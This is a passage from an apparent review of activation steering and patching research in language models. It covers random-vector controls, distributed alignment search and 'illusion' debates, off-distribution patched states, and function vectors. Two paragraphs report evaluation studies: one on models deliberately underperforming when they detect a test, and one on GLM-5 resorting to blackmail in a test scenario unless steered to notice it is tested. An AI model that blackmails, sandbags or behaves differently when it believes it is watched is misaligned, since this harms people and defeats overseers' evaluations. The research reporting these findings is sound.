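Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, they computed a difference of means v from 50 pairs of prompts. They steered the middle layer with v and with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector orthogonal to v, and had separate classifiers score the outputs for the trait. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With ten random vectors per trait and 100 test prompts, the average size of d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they treat a difference as negligible.

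Sampling error alone could produce values like these. If two independent groups of 100 outputs came from the same treatment, the absolute value of Cohen's d would still average about 0.11. So the test found almost no difference between steering with v and steering with v + v⊥.

How much this result means depends on how long v⊥ was relative to v. The length of v⊥ was 1, but Venkatesh and Kurapath don't say how long v was in this test, and a difference of means can have any length. If v had a length of 10, adding v⊥ would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and any theory would predict almost the same behaviour. If v also had a length of 1, the turn would be 45 degrees and the result would be much more informative. It also matters how strongly v itself affected the trait, since if v had barely changed it, adding v⊥ would not have made much difference either.

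Another of their tests avoids the problem of length by giving v⊥ the same norm as v. It measures how far the scores for the next token move. Dividing the movement caused by adding v⊥ to v by the movement caused by v alone gives these ratios:

| Trait | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Truthfulness | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| Politeness | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Agreeableness | 0.85 | 0.71 |

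In Qwen, a random orthogonal vector moved the scores about as much as the steering vector did, and in Llama it moved them more than half as much. If the added vectors lay in the null space, these ratios would be close to zero. The vectors may have little effect on the trait, but they change the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead compare the effect of adding v⊥ with the effect of replacing v with a random vector of the same norm. Adding v⊥ changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v did, which they take as support for equivalence. But adding v⊥ shifts the activations by the length of v, while replacing v with a random vector, which is nearly orthogonal to it, shifts them by √2 times that length. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, mainly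 because replacing v also removes v's own effect, which in Llama was larger than that of a random vector.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that between 86% and 94% of the activation space has no effect on the output. They based this estimate on the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts, not on the Jacobian. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still change the output a great deal, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the null space they estimated coincides with the Jacobian's. In a test of whether the result holds for new topics and genres, Cohen's d between v and v + v⊥ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but greater variance would normally make Cohen's d smaller.

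### Vectors from different methods

Comparing vectors that researchers obtained independently is more informative than adding random parts to one vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared their difference-of-means vectors with the direction in which activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d between their effects was never above 0.26. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, so either the model responds in a strongly nonlinear way or neither vector changed the sentiment much.

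Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors using seven types of prompt. The vectors often differed in direction, but no type of prompt was clearly best for steering. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes models that had to learn that a codename such as "City 12345" stands for London. Adding the difference between the activations for "London" and for the codename worked well in early layers. A steering vector trained for the same kind of task had very low cosine similarity with that difference, and repeating the training from another random start gave yet another vector.

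Even without the null-space proof, these results support the conclusion that effective vectors are not unique, but they don't show that all directions work equally well. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the wanted and unwanted behaviour were further apart. On many individual prompts, their vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. They conclude that steering is unreliable when a model does not represent the behaviour with a coherent direction.

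### Comparisons with random vectors

Adding a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector shows how much of an effect comes just from disturbing the network. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for explaining things by analogy raised Gemma-2-9B-IT's overall score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of equal norm left it unchanged. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, reports that rotating within a plane defined by two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

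Random vectors do sometimes change a model's output. In an experiment on the OLMo model, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) measured how often the output contained what it calls "social" events. A random direction lowered this rate by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. The direction chosen with a probe had a much larger effect. At the lower strength, it made the rate 23.7 points higher or 17.8 points lower than the random direction did, depending on its sign. Both differences were larger at the higher strength.

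When the effect under study is smaller, random directions can account for all of it. The independent study *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* looked for a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that indicates whether a prompt presents itself as a test, then asked whether steering along it changes how much the model deliberately underperforms. At layer 24, accuracy changed by 11.3 percentage points between the two extremes of steering, but the change was the opposite of the one predicted, and 24 random directions of equal norm had effects just as large. At layer 12, the direction identified tests well even with new wording, but steering along it changed accuracy by only 1.8 points, also within the random range. The author warns that the steering was gentle and that stronger steering might give a different result.

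The choice of random vectors also matters. In an informal comparison on GPT-2, vectors drawn evenly from all directions affected the output much less than random vectors drawn to match how real activations vary. A control that uses evenly drawn vectors may therefore be too easy to beat.

The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly found an example of this when it repeated, on the open-weight model GLM-5, a method that Anthropic uses to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. The test scenario gave the model an opportunity for blackmail. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article, the team also made control vectors from unrelated sentence pairs. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or the bottom shelf. Steering with this vector reportedly changed the rate of blackmail as much as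 the intended vectors did. In one direction the model usually resorted to blackmail, and in the other it often said that it was being tested and did not resort to blackmail. If the article is accurate, a vector that reflects a real difference in meaning can have a large and consistent effect on a behaviour unrelated to that meaning.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, using features from a sparse autoencoder and vectors from contrasting descriptions of a scenario as fictional or real. Both methods reduced how often the model said that it was being tested. The features related to evaluation had also become active more often later in training, which is separate evidence linking them to the behaviour. The drop alone is weaker evidence, since the bookshelf vector also seems to have changed how often GLM-5 mentioned a test.

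Even a good set of random controls leaves room for many other effective directions. If a share p of all directions evokes the behaviour, the probability that m random ones all fail is

(1 − p)ᵐ

For m = 24, the chance that every random direction fails stays above 5% until the effective fraction p reaches about 12%, so 24 failures are compatible with one direction in nine being effective. In the version of the code experiment with a large set of effective directions, random vectors would almost always fail, even though a search could find hundreds that work. To show that one direction is privileged, researchers therefore need to compare it with the best orthogonal vector they can find by searching. This gives the alternatives the same advantage that training gave to edits at random heads.

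## Interventions that produce an effect the network does not

A search is a better test than random draws of whether a direction is privileged. But if it scores directions only by whether they produce the right output, it can find one that works in a way the network never does. Researchers have studied this most closely in patching, where copying a small part of a state from one run into another can change the output more than copying the whole state.

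### Patching part of a state

Ordinary activation patching replaces all of a component's activations. Subspace patching replaces only the part that lies along chosen directions. Let h_b be the state in the base run, which the experimenter alters, and h_s the state in the source run, which supplies the new value. For one direction v of length 1, the patched state is

ĥ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

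Everything at right angles to v keeps its value from the base run.

There are far too many directions to try them all, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to learn which one to patch. The experimenter first writes down a hypothesis about how the network solves a task, in the form of a small program with named variables. For each pair of inputs, the program gives the answer c that the network should produce if one variable had its value from the source input and everything else stayed the same. Training then adjusts v, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise the average of

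−log p(c | base input, ĥ)

Finally, the experimenter patches new pairs along v and measures the share for which the model answers c, called the interchange accuracy. The method can also learn several directions at once. Training uses only the model's output, so it does not check whether the network itself uses v.

### An example with two numbers

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how such a search can mislead. A network with a two-number state is enough to show this. The first number is −1 for the base input and 1 for the source input, but it has no outgoing weight. The second number is always 0 and has an outgoing weight of 1, so the output is 0 for both inputs.

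| What the experimenter patches | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two states differ by (2, 0). The part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), and adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The patch turns a difference in the first number, which the output ignores, into a change in the second number, which the inputs never affect. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction "disconnected" and the second "dormant". They prove that a patch moves the state furthest along the dormant direction when v combines the two equally, as the diagonal does.

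Patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives an output of −1, so the effects of the two diagonals cancel when the experimenter copies the whole state.

### A layer that contributes little

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and three heads in later layers use this information to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups but contributes little.

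That block has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in these activations. They then patched between sentences that differed only in that order, which should make the model answer "John". Their main measure is

fall in the gap = 1 − (gap after patching / gap before)

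where the gap is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". A positive value means that the patch worked at least partly, and 100% means that it removed the model's preference for "Mary". A negative value means that the preference grew.

| What they patched at the last token | Fall in the gap | Answers switched to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
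| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The gap averages about 3.5 before patching, or odds of 33 to 1 for "Mary". A 46.7% fall in the gap reduces these odds to roughly 6.5 to 1. But patching the whole block, which includes everything along the learned direction, slightly raised the odds of "Mary".

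Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on the activations of an MLP block whose random weights were scaled to give outputs of the usual size. They patched this block and added the resulting change in its output to the real block's output. The gap fell even more than with the original direction. The random block's activations carry the order of the names because the residual stream supplies it, but its weights cannot store anything the model learned. This is strong evidence that a learned direction can evoke a behaviour from a unit that does not store it.

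The result for the whole block does not prove that the block plays no part. Two of its directions could both carry the order of the names and have opposite effects that cancel, like the two diagonals in the example. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they have no definition of the true mechanism to compare with. They consider real cancellation unlikely because a misleading direction should exist in almost any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of those blocks took part in the task.

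They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one of these directions makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", although patching the whole block barely changes the scores. In layers 20 to 35, an edit made with ROME, a method for writing a new fact into one layer, had nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact, since an edit can activate a dormant route through a block regardless of what the block did before.

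### Whether these effects are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object to calling these effects illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they regard the effects as facts about the geometry of representations. They find the evidence for such effects in real language models weak, but say that a well-supported case would reveal "latent causal structure" and would not be a cause for worry.

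Their main argument concerns another small network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x), multiplies the three numbers by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results, so its output is x. The third number seems to carry the input to the output. Yet patching along the diagonal of the first two numbers changes the output just as much as patching the third.

To detect an illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of a direction and see whether the rest still works. Wu and colleagues calculate that the third number's direction keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject the direction that seems obviously right. But they leave the remaining part shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues scale it back to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that scaling would make the loss even larger. In fact it removes the loss. With x = 1 in the base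 run and 5 in the source run, the scaled direction (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output

2 × 1.6 + 1 × 1.8 = 5

which is the full effect. The diagonal also keeps its full effect when scaled, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So the criticism fails as stated, but the test cannot separate the two directions here either.

Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the coordinates makes the diagonal look like the natural carrier and the third number look like a mixture. In a network this small, the choice of which direction counts as the real one may be arbitrary. In GPT-2, the same change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP block's activations with the residual stream, which are separate components. Also unlike in GPT-2, patching the small network's whole state has the full effect, so the small network has no parallel to the −8%, the most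 informative number in the GPT-2 results.

Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that switches only 4.2% of answers does not count as a finding. They point out that the gap can fall by a large fraction when the model's output has barely changed. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the gap falls by about half. This is a fair warning, but the gap in their example starts at only 0.02. In GPT-2 it averages about 3.5, so halving it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to one answer, and that three with an effect of this size would reliably switch it.

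The criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may do no more than produce the source's answer, and Wu and colleagues expect that it would not work for other facts. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about how GPT-2 XL recalls facts in general. They still show that training a direction on one pair of facts can be enough to make a chosen block evoke a chosen answer.

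The two teams agree more about the MLP block in GPT-2 small than their wording suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP activations. They concluded that these activations carry hardly any information about the order of the names. The teams still disagree about how to interpret the effect that intervening on the block produces anyway. This effect shows that the later heads respond to the altered state as if the names had changed places. But a claim about storage depends on where the network's own information comes from, and a latent response in the later heads is not evidence that the block supplies it.

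### How a part can have more effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 results, the learned direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, although Makelov and colleagues consider that direction faithful to the model's computation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two states, and let w list how strongly each activation affects the output, measured as the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. For small changes,

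effect of patching the whole state = w · Δ

effect of patching along d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

where d has length 1. If the experimenter splits the space into directions at right angles, the effects of patching along each of them add up to w · Δ. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts together push the output back.

For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that any direction can have is

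½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

and the direction halfway between w and Δ achieves it. In the two-number example, Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 0, and the formula gives ½(0 + 2) = 1 for the diagonal.

A part can also exceed the whole when the whole does have an effect. If Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1. The halfway direction has an effect of 1.207, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. More generally, if θ is the angle between w and Δ and is less than 90 degrees, the largest possible effect of a direction, as a multiple of the whole state's effect, is

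½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

This equals 1 only when w and Δ point the same way. A larger effect therefore does not mean that a direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

The training objective determines how much of this extra effect a method produces. The usual loss for DAS reaches zero only when the model gives the source's answer a probability of 1. The model normally gives it a lower probability even when run on the source input itself, so training keeps rewarding directions that push the output further than the network would. An objective with a fixed target effect does not reward going past that target.

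### Tests in fourteen models

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this on the residual stream after the last layer at the final position. Patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, and they call this effect T. They trained DAS in fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion weights, on up to 90 tasks, including grammatical agreement, sentiment and facts about cities.

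DAS with its usual loss had an effect significantly above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then started from the same initial directions but trained them to minimise the squared difference between their effect and T. The resulting effects differed from T by a median of 3.0%. Since only the loss had changed, this is good evidence that most of the excess comes from the loss.

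Tanyel and Ayvaz used the angle θ to predict the largest possible effect before any training. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum effect of about 3.3 times T. The median prediction error was 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz left Gemma-2-9B out of this comparison after seeing its results, which fitted the theory less well because the model limits its final scores with a nonlinear function.

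Most claims about localisation concern places earlier in a network, where patching the whole state need not have the effect T. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of patching the whole state at each of 18,221 places in six models with at most about a billion weights, where a place is one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of them, or 90%. For example, at the word "cherished" in a film review, at layer 10 of a small Qwen model, patching the whole state had an effect of 0.09 T, while patching along the learned direction had an effect of 0.86 T.

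At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T. But a map based on DAS alone would mark all of these places as ones where the network uses the variable.

Many of these effects depended on attention. A learned direction can make the last position attend more strongly to the patched word, even when patching the word's whole state leaves that attention unchanged. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base-run values, the total effect across the 4,300 places fell by 75%. For "cherished", the effect of the learned direction fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T.

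These results may be relevant to published comparisons of methods. CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues released in 2024, ranks methods by how strongly their patches change a model's output. DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the positions of base and source tokens, and that this swap affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten tasks, DAS scored higher than patching the whole state in all 90 results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600.

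### The whole state as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside every learned effect. Patching the whole state involves no training, so a training objective cannot inflate the result. If the learned effect is larger, the excess should not count as stronger evidence about that location. If patching the whole state has no effect, a learned effect at the same location is not evidence that the network uses that location.

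A place may affect the output only in combination with another, so the test also patches the whole state together with one other part of the sentence and uses the larger result. This would still miss an effect that needs three or more parts, and it cannot rule out that a block contains two real signals that cancel. Even then, only their net effect reaches the output, so the learned direction still produces something that the network does not produce through that place.

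The comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction corresponds to something the network uses. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has 1.14 times the effect of the whole state, but it keeps most of that effect without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also found that the heads known to write the order of the names write along this direction. A direction can therefore have an inflated effect and still correspond to something the network uses. A large effect from the whole state shows only that the state carries information that matters later, since a state that only relayed the information would have the same effect.

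Some directions that researchers extract have this problem less than others. In the six smaller models, patching along a difference of means had close to the same effect as patching the whole state, because that direction had not been trained to produce a larger effect. But these experiments copied values between runs, while steering adds a vector of any chosen length, so the same numbers do not apply to steering.

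### States outside the network's normal range

Interventions can also be checked by asking whether the network could ever reach the altered state by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that patching often creates states outside the normal range, even when every value comes from a real run. Suppose one kind of input produces states that fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of √2 r from the centre. The paper proves that copying single coordinates will eventually produce a state outside almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. It also measures how far interventions using mean differences, sparse autoencoders and DAS shift states away from normal ones.

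Such a shift can be harmless, for instance when it lies in the null space of the next weight matrix, or when it changes the size of a number but not its sign and later layers respond only to the sign. A shift undermines a claim about the normal mechanism when it activates what the paper calls a hidden pathway, a route that is inactive for all natural inputs of the kind being studied.

The paper's example has four activations that feed three neurons:

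u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if any of the neurons is active, and to class B otherwise. Class A inputs produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the neurons. None of the four states activates u₃.

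The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network assigns to class A only because u₃ is now active. Adding the same vector to (0, 0, 1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates u₁, a neuron that class A inputs also use. So one vector can evoke the same answer through a normal route for one input and a hidden route for another, and its average success would not show which route each input took.

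A shift can also have no visible effect in one context and change the answer in another. The paper adds a third class and a number that represents the context. In some contexts the altered state still leads to class A, as intended, but in others it leads to the third class, which no natural state would produce in those contexts. Finding every such case would require testing the intervention in every possible context.

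Whether a shift is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. The neuron u₃ is compatible with the claim that adding the vector can turn B into A, but it undermines the claim that the network normally recognises class A that way. The same distinction applies to the debate about illusions. Wu and colleagues are mostly interested in what a network's structure makes possible, while Makelov and colleagues are mostly interested in what the network does on ordinary inputs.

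A partial remedy is to penalise, in the training loss, the distance between the patched state and an average of natural states with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought DAS states closer to the normal range without lowering interchange accuracy. But a patched state close to natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway. The size of a patch is also an unreliable warning. Many of the vectors that made a model write code were unusually long, but a patch along a learned direction is never longer than the difference between the two natural states. In the two-number example, the patched state (0, 1) is exactly as far from the origin as the natural states (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

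Researchers still have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so researchers can't check a proposed method against known answers.

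## An edited value that later steps compute with

Researchers can more easily tell whether an intervention works for the right reason when they know what the network should compute next. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) made this possible by training a language model on a rule they had chosen. They changed one intermediate value inside the model and checked whether the next step was correct for the new value.

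### A running state with a known rule

The rule comes from a group, a set of elements in which multiplying any two gives another element of the set. One version of the task uses Q8, whose elements are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, with

i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1

The other version uses D8, the eight rotations and reflections of a square. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, and each move changes the state by

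new state = move × current state

The order of multiplication matters in both groups. In Q8, for instance, ij is k but ji is −k.

The model never sees this algebra. It reads and writes each state as two tokens, one for a region (00, 01, 10 or 11) and one for a further bit, which Shih and colleagues call the hidden bit although the model writes it out. Each move always flips the same digit of the region, so the region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the hidden bit also depends on their order. Take the moves T, which stands for j, and Q, which stands for i. T followed by Q gives

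(00, 0) → (01, 0) → (11, 1)

and Q followed by T gives

(00, 0) → (10, 0) → (11, 0)

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 11,346 examples for each group. The model learned to write the state after every move and then the final state. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same moves to write only the final state.

### Overwriting one bit

The experimenters supply the correct states up to some point and then change the activations at the token for the current hidden bit, in layer 12. Let μ(s) be the average activation at this token when the state is s, and let s̃ be the state with the same region but the opposite hidden bit. The edit is

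h̃ = h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

where Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a small set of directions. The text still shows the old bit.

Suppose that the text says (11, 1) and the edit changes the hidden bit to 0. In Q8 the next state should then be:

| Next move | From the written state (11, 1) | From the edited state (11, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| T | (10, 0) | (10, 1) |
| Q | (01, 1) | (01, 0) |

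An edit that only made the model favour "1" would give the right hidden bit after T and the wrong one after Q. To be right after both moves, the model has to combine the edited bit with the move. Correct answers after both therefore rule out a push towards one token, which could explain a single changed answer.

After the edit, the next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8. Edits of the same kind in random directions produced a match about 2% of the time. When Shih and colleagues kept the edited state but changed the move, the answer that fitted the actual move was ahead of the one that fitted the other move by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

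The prompt lists all the moves at the start, so the activation at the current state could already contain the next state. To test this, the researchers copied the activation from a sequence in which the same state had a different continuation. The model followed the move in its own prompt 80% of the time in Q8 and 90% in D8, and otherwise followed the copied continuation. The edit therefore mostly supplied the current state rather than an already computed next state. Replacing the entire activation at the token had no greater effect than the small edit, so there is no sign of the inflated effects that learned directions can have.

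Under both rules, a move either keeps the hidden bit or flips it, so changing the current bit always reverses the next one. An edit that instead reversed the model's next bit, whatever it was going to be, would also pass all these tests. But that edit would still have to interact with the move, and the combined effect would be the same as applying the rule to the new value. The tests leave open only the order in which the model combines the edit and the move.

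The result also held in Mistral-7B, where the next bit matched the edited state in 93% of cases in Q8 and 94% in D8. In copies of that model that were not trained on intermediate states, agreement was close to chance, although a simple classifier could read the current bit perfectly from all of them. Being able to read a value from an activation therefore doesn't show that the model uses it. The comparison is less informative about why those copies failed, because they had not learned to write the next state.

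The researchers also edited states that the model had written itself, using only runs that were correct up to that point. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of cases in Q8 and 84% in D8. The edit persists partly because the model writes down the first altered state and can read it again at the next step.

### A compact value and a compact mechanism

The edit reaches its full effect with only one direction in Q8 and two in D8, out of the 3,584 dimensions of the residual stream. In D8, the direction that accounts for most of the variance does not work by itself, and the effect comes from the second direction. The value is a single bit in both groups, so the need for two directions in D8 may reflect how the researchers ranked them.

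The route by which this bit affects the next step can be much less compact. To find it, Shih and colleagues ablated attention connections, each of which lets one position draw on another at a particular layer. They scored the edit by

S = P(next bit fits the edited state) − P(next bit fits the original state)

In Q8, one connection in layer 22 carries the hidden bit to the position where the model predicts the next bit. Ablating this connection lowered S by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035, and restoring it brought the effect back. Ablating the corresponding connection from the region token made almost no difference.

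In D8, no single component removed more than 24% of the effect, but a set of four connections removed 68.7% on average over ten samples of test items. Shih and colleagues used two of these samples to choose the set, and the average over the other eight was 68.4%. The set also removed more of the effect than 99.6% of randomly drawn sets of four connections did.

| Connection in D8 | Fall in S when ablated alone | Further fall when added to the other three |
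|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, from the current hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, from the move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, from the current hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, from the current hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |

The layer 23 connection seems the least important of the four when it alone is ablated, but it matters a great deal once the others are gone. The connections partly replace one another, as backup heads do. The mechanism for using the hidden bit in D8 is therefore more complex than the one or two directions that control it.

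Even in Q8, the layer 22 connection is not essential to the task. When the researchers ablated it without editing the state, the model still gave the right hidden bit in about 80% of cases, so it must have other ways to obtain the bit, perhaps from the earlier states and moves in the text. The 94% figure measures how much of the edit's effect depends on the connection, not how much of the model's ability to do the task depends on it.

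### Where the rule is

These experiments show that the activation at the edited token carries the current value and that later steps compute with it. The value comes from the starting state and the moves in the prompt, and is gone when the run ends.

The prompt, however, never states the rule. For each of the four regions and four moves, the rule specifies whether to keep or flip the hidden bit, which makes 16 bits of information. The edit supplies only one bit, and the same new value leads to different results in models trained on different groups. From (11, 0), the move T leads to (10, 1) in Q8 and to (10, 0) in D8. The model must therefore store the rule in its weights.

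Neither the edit nor the ablated connections show which weights hold the rule. Fine-tuning made small changes to every layer. The search for the route also covered bands of these changes in layers 12 to 27, and ablating any one band in Q8 lowered S by at most about 0.1. The rule may be spread over several bands, or several may hold copies of it. The layer 22 connection relays the hidden bit to where the model uses it.

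### Function vectors

Most steering lacks a known rule to test it against. A common example is the function vector, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced as a way to make a model perform a task without showing it any examples. They start with prompts that demonstrate a task, such as ten words each followed by its opposite, and then give a new word. They also make a version of each prompt in which they shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything. For each attention head they measure the indirect effect, as in causal tracing, of replacing the head's output on a shuffled prompt with its average output ō_h over the intact prompts. If A is the set of heads with the largest average effects across tasks, the function vector is

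v = Σ ō_h, summed over the heads in A

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues computed v from ten heads and added it at layer 9, at the last token of a prompt that contained only the new word. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only words the model got right when given ten examples. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

Todd and colleagues say that the vector triggers the task and does not perform it. The task of finding opposites shows why. If adding a fixed vector v to the vector for a word produced its opposite, then

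bad = good + v and good = bad + v

which together require v to be zero. The same function vector works for both words, so the rest of the model must find the opposite in each case. The vector also has much less effect in late layers, where little of the model remains to do this work.

The model does not carry this information equally at every point in a prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors come mainly from the colon tokens just before an answer.

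### Steering compared with the model's own states

Shih and colleagues also built a function vector for changing the hidden bit in Q8. It produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But it was 2.19 times as long as the direct edit, and the cosine between the two was only 0.254. They conclude that edits with similar success rates can change the activations in different ways.

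However, the function vector may still work partly through the same direction. Its component along the direct edit is about

2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56

times the length of that edit. A vector can thus look mostly unrelated to the edit and still contain more than half of it. Removing this component and steering with the remainder would show how much it matters.

The researchers compared steering with the model's own activations on two ordinary language tasks, present-to-past conversion in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the natural change that the examples bring about as the difference between the activations on a correct prompt and on its shuffled version. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

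The table shows how far each intervention on the shuffled prompt moved the model towards the right answer. A value of 1 is the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations at the last token in every remaining layer.

| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at the strength that worked | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector shortened to the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's activation copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
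| Natural change lengthened to match the function vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

At natural length, the function vector and the model's own activation both had almost no effect. The long vector that succeeded therefore did not work by recreating the state that a correct prompt produces at that layer. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked about as well, so the effect was not specific to the task. In Llama, the vector's direction clearly mattered, because the other long vectors had little effect or the opposite effect.

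The model's own activation failed, which is less surprising given where the researchers intervened. They added the vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but built them from heads in later layers (16 to 18 in Qwen and 13 in Llama). On a correct prompt, those heads have not yet written anything at the earlier layer, so the activation there may not identify the task. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model might construct a task state later or hold it at other positions. They also chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common such large vectors are.

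The researchers also tested whether the vector soon leaves behind a state that no longer depends on it. They added the vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they delayed the subtraction until roughly layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama, so the model had not turned the vector's effect into a lasting task state early on.

### Steering along the states a model visits

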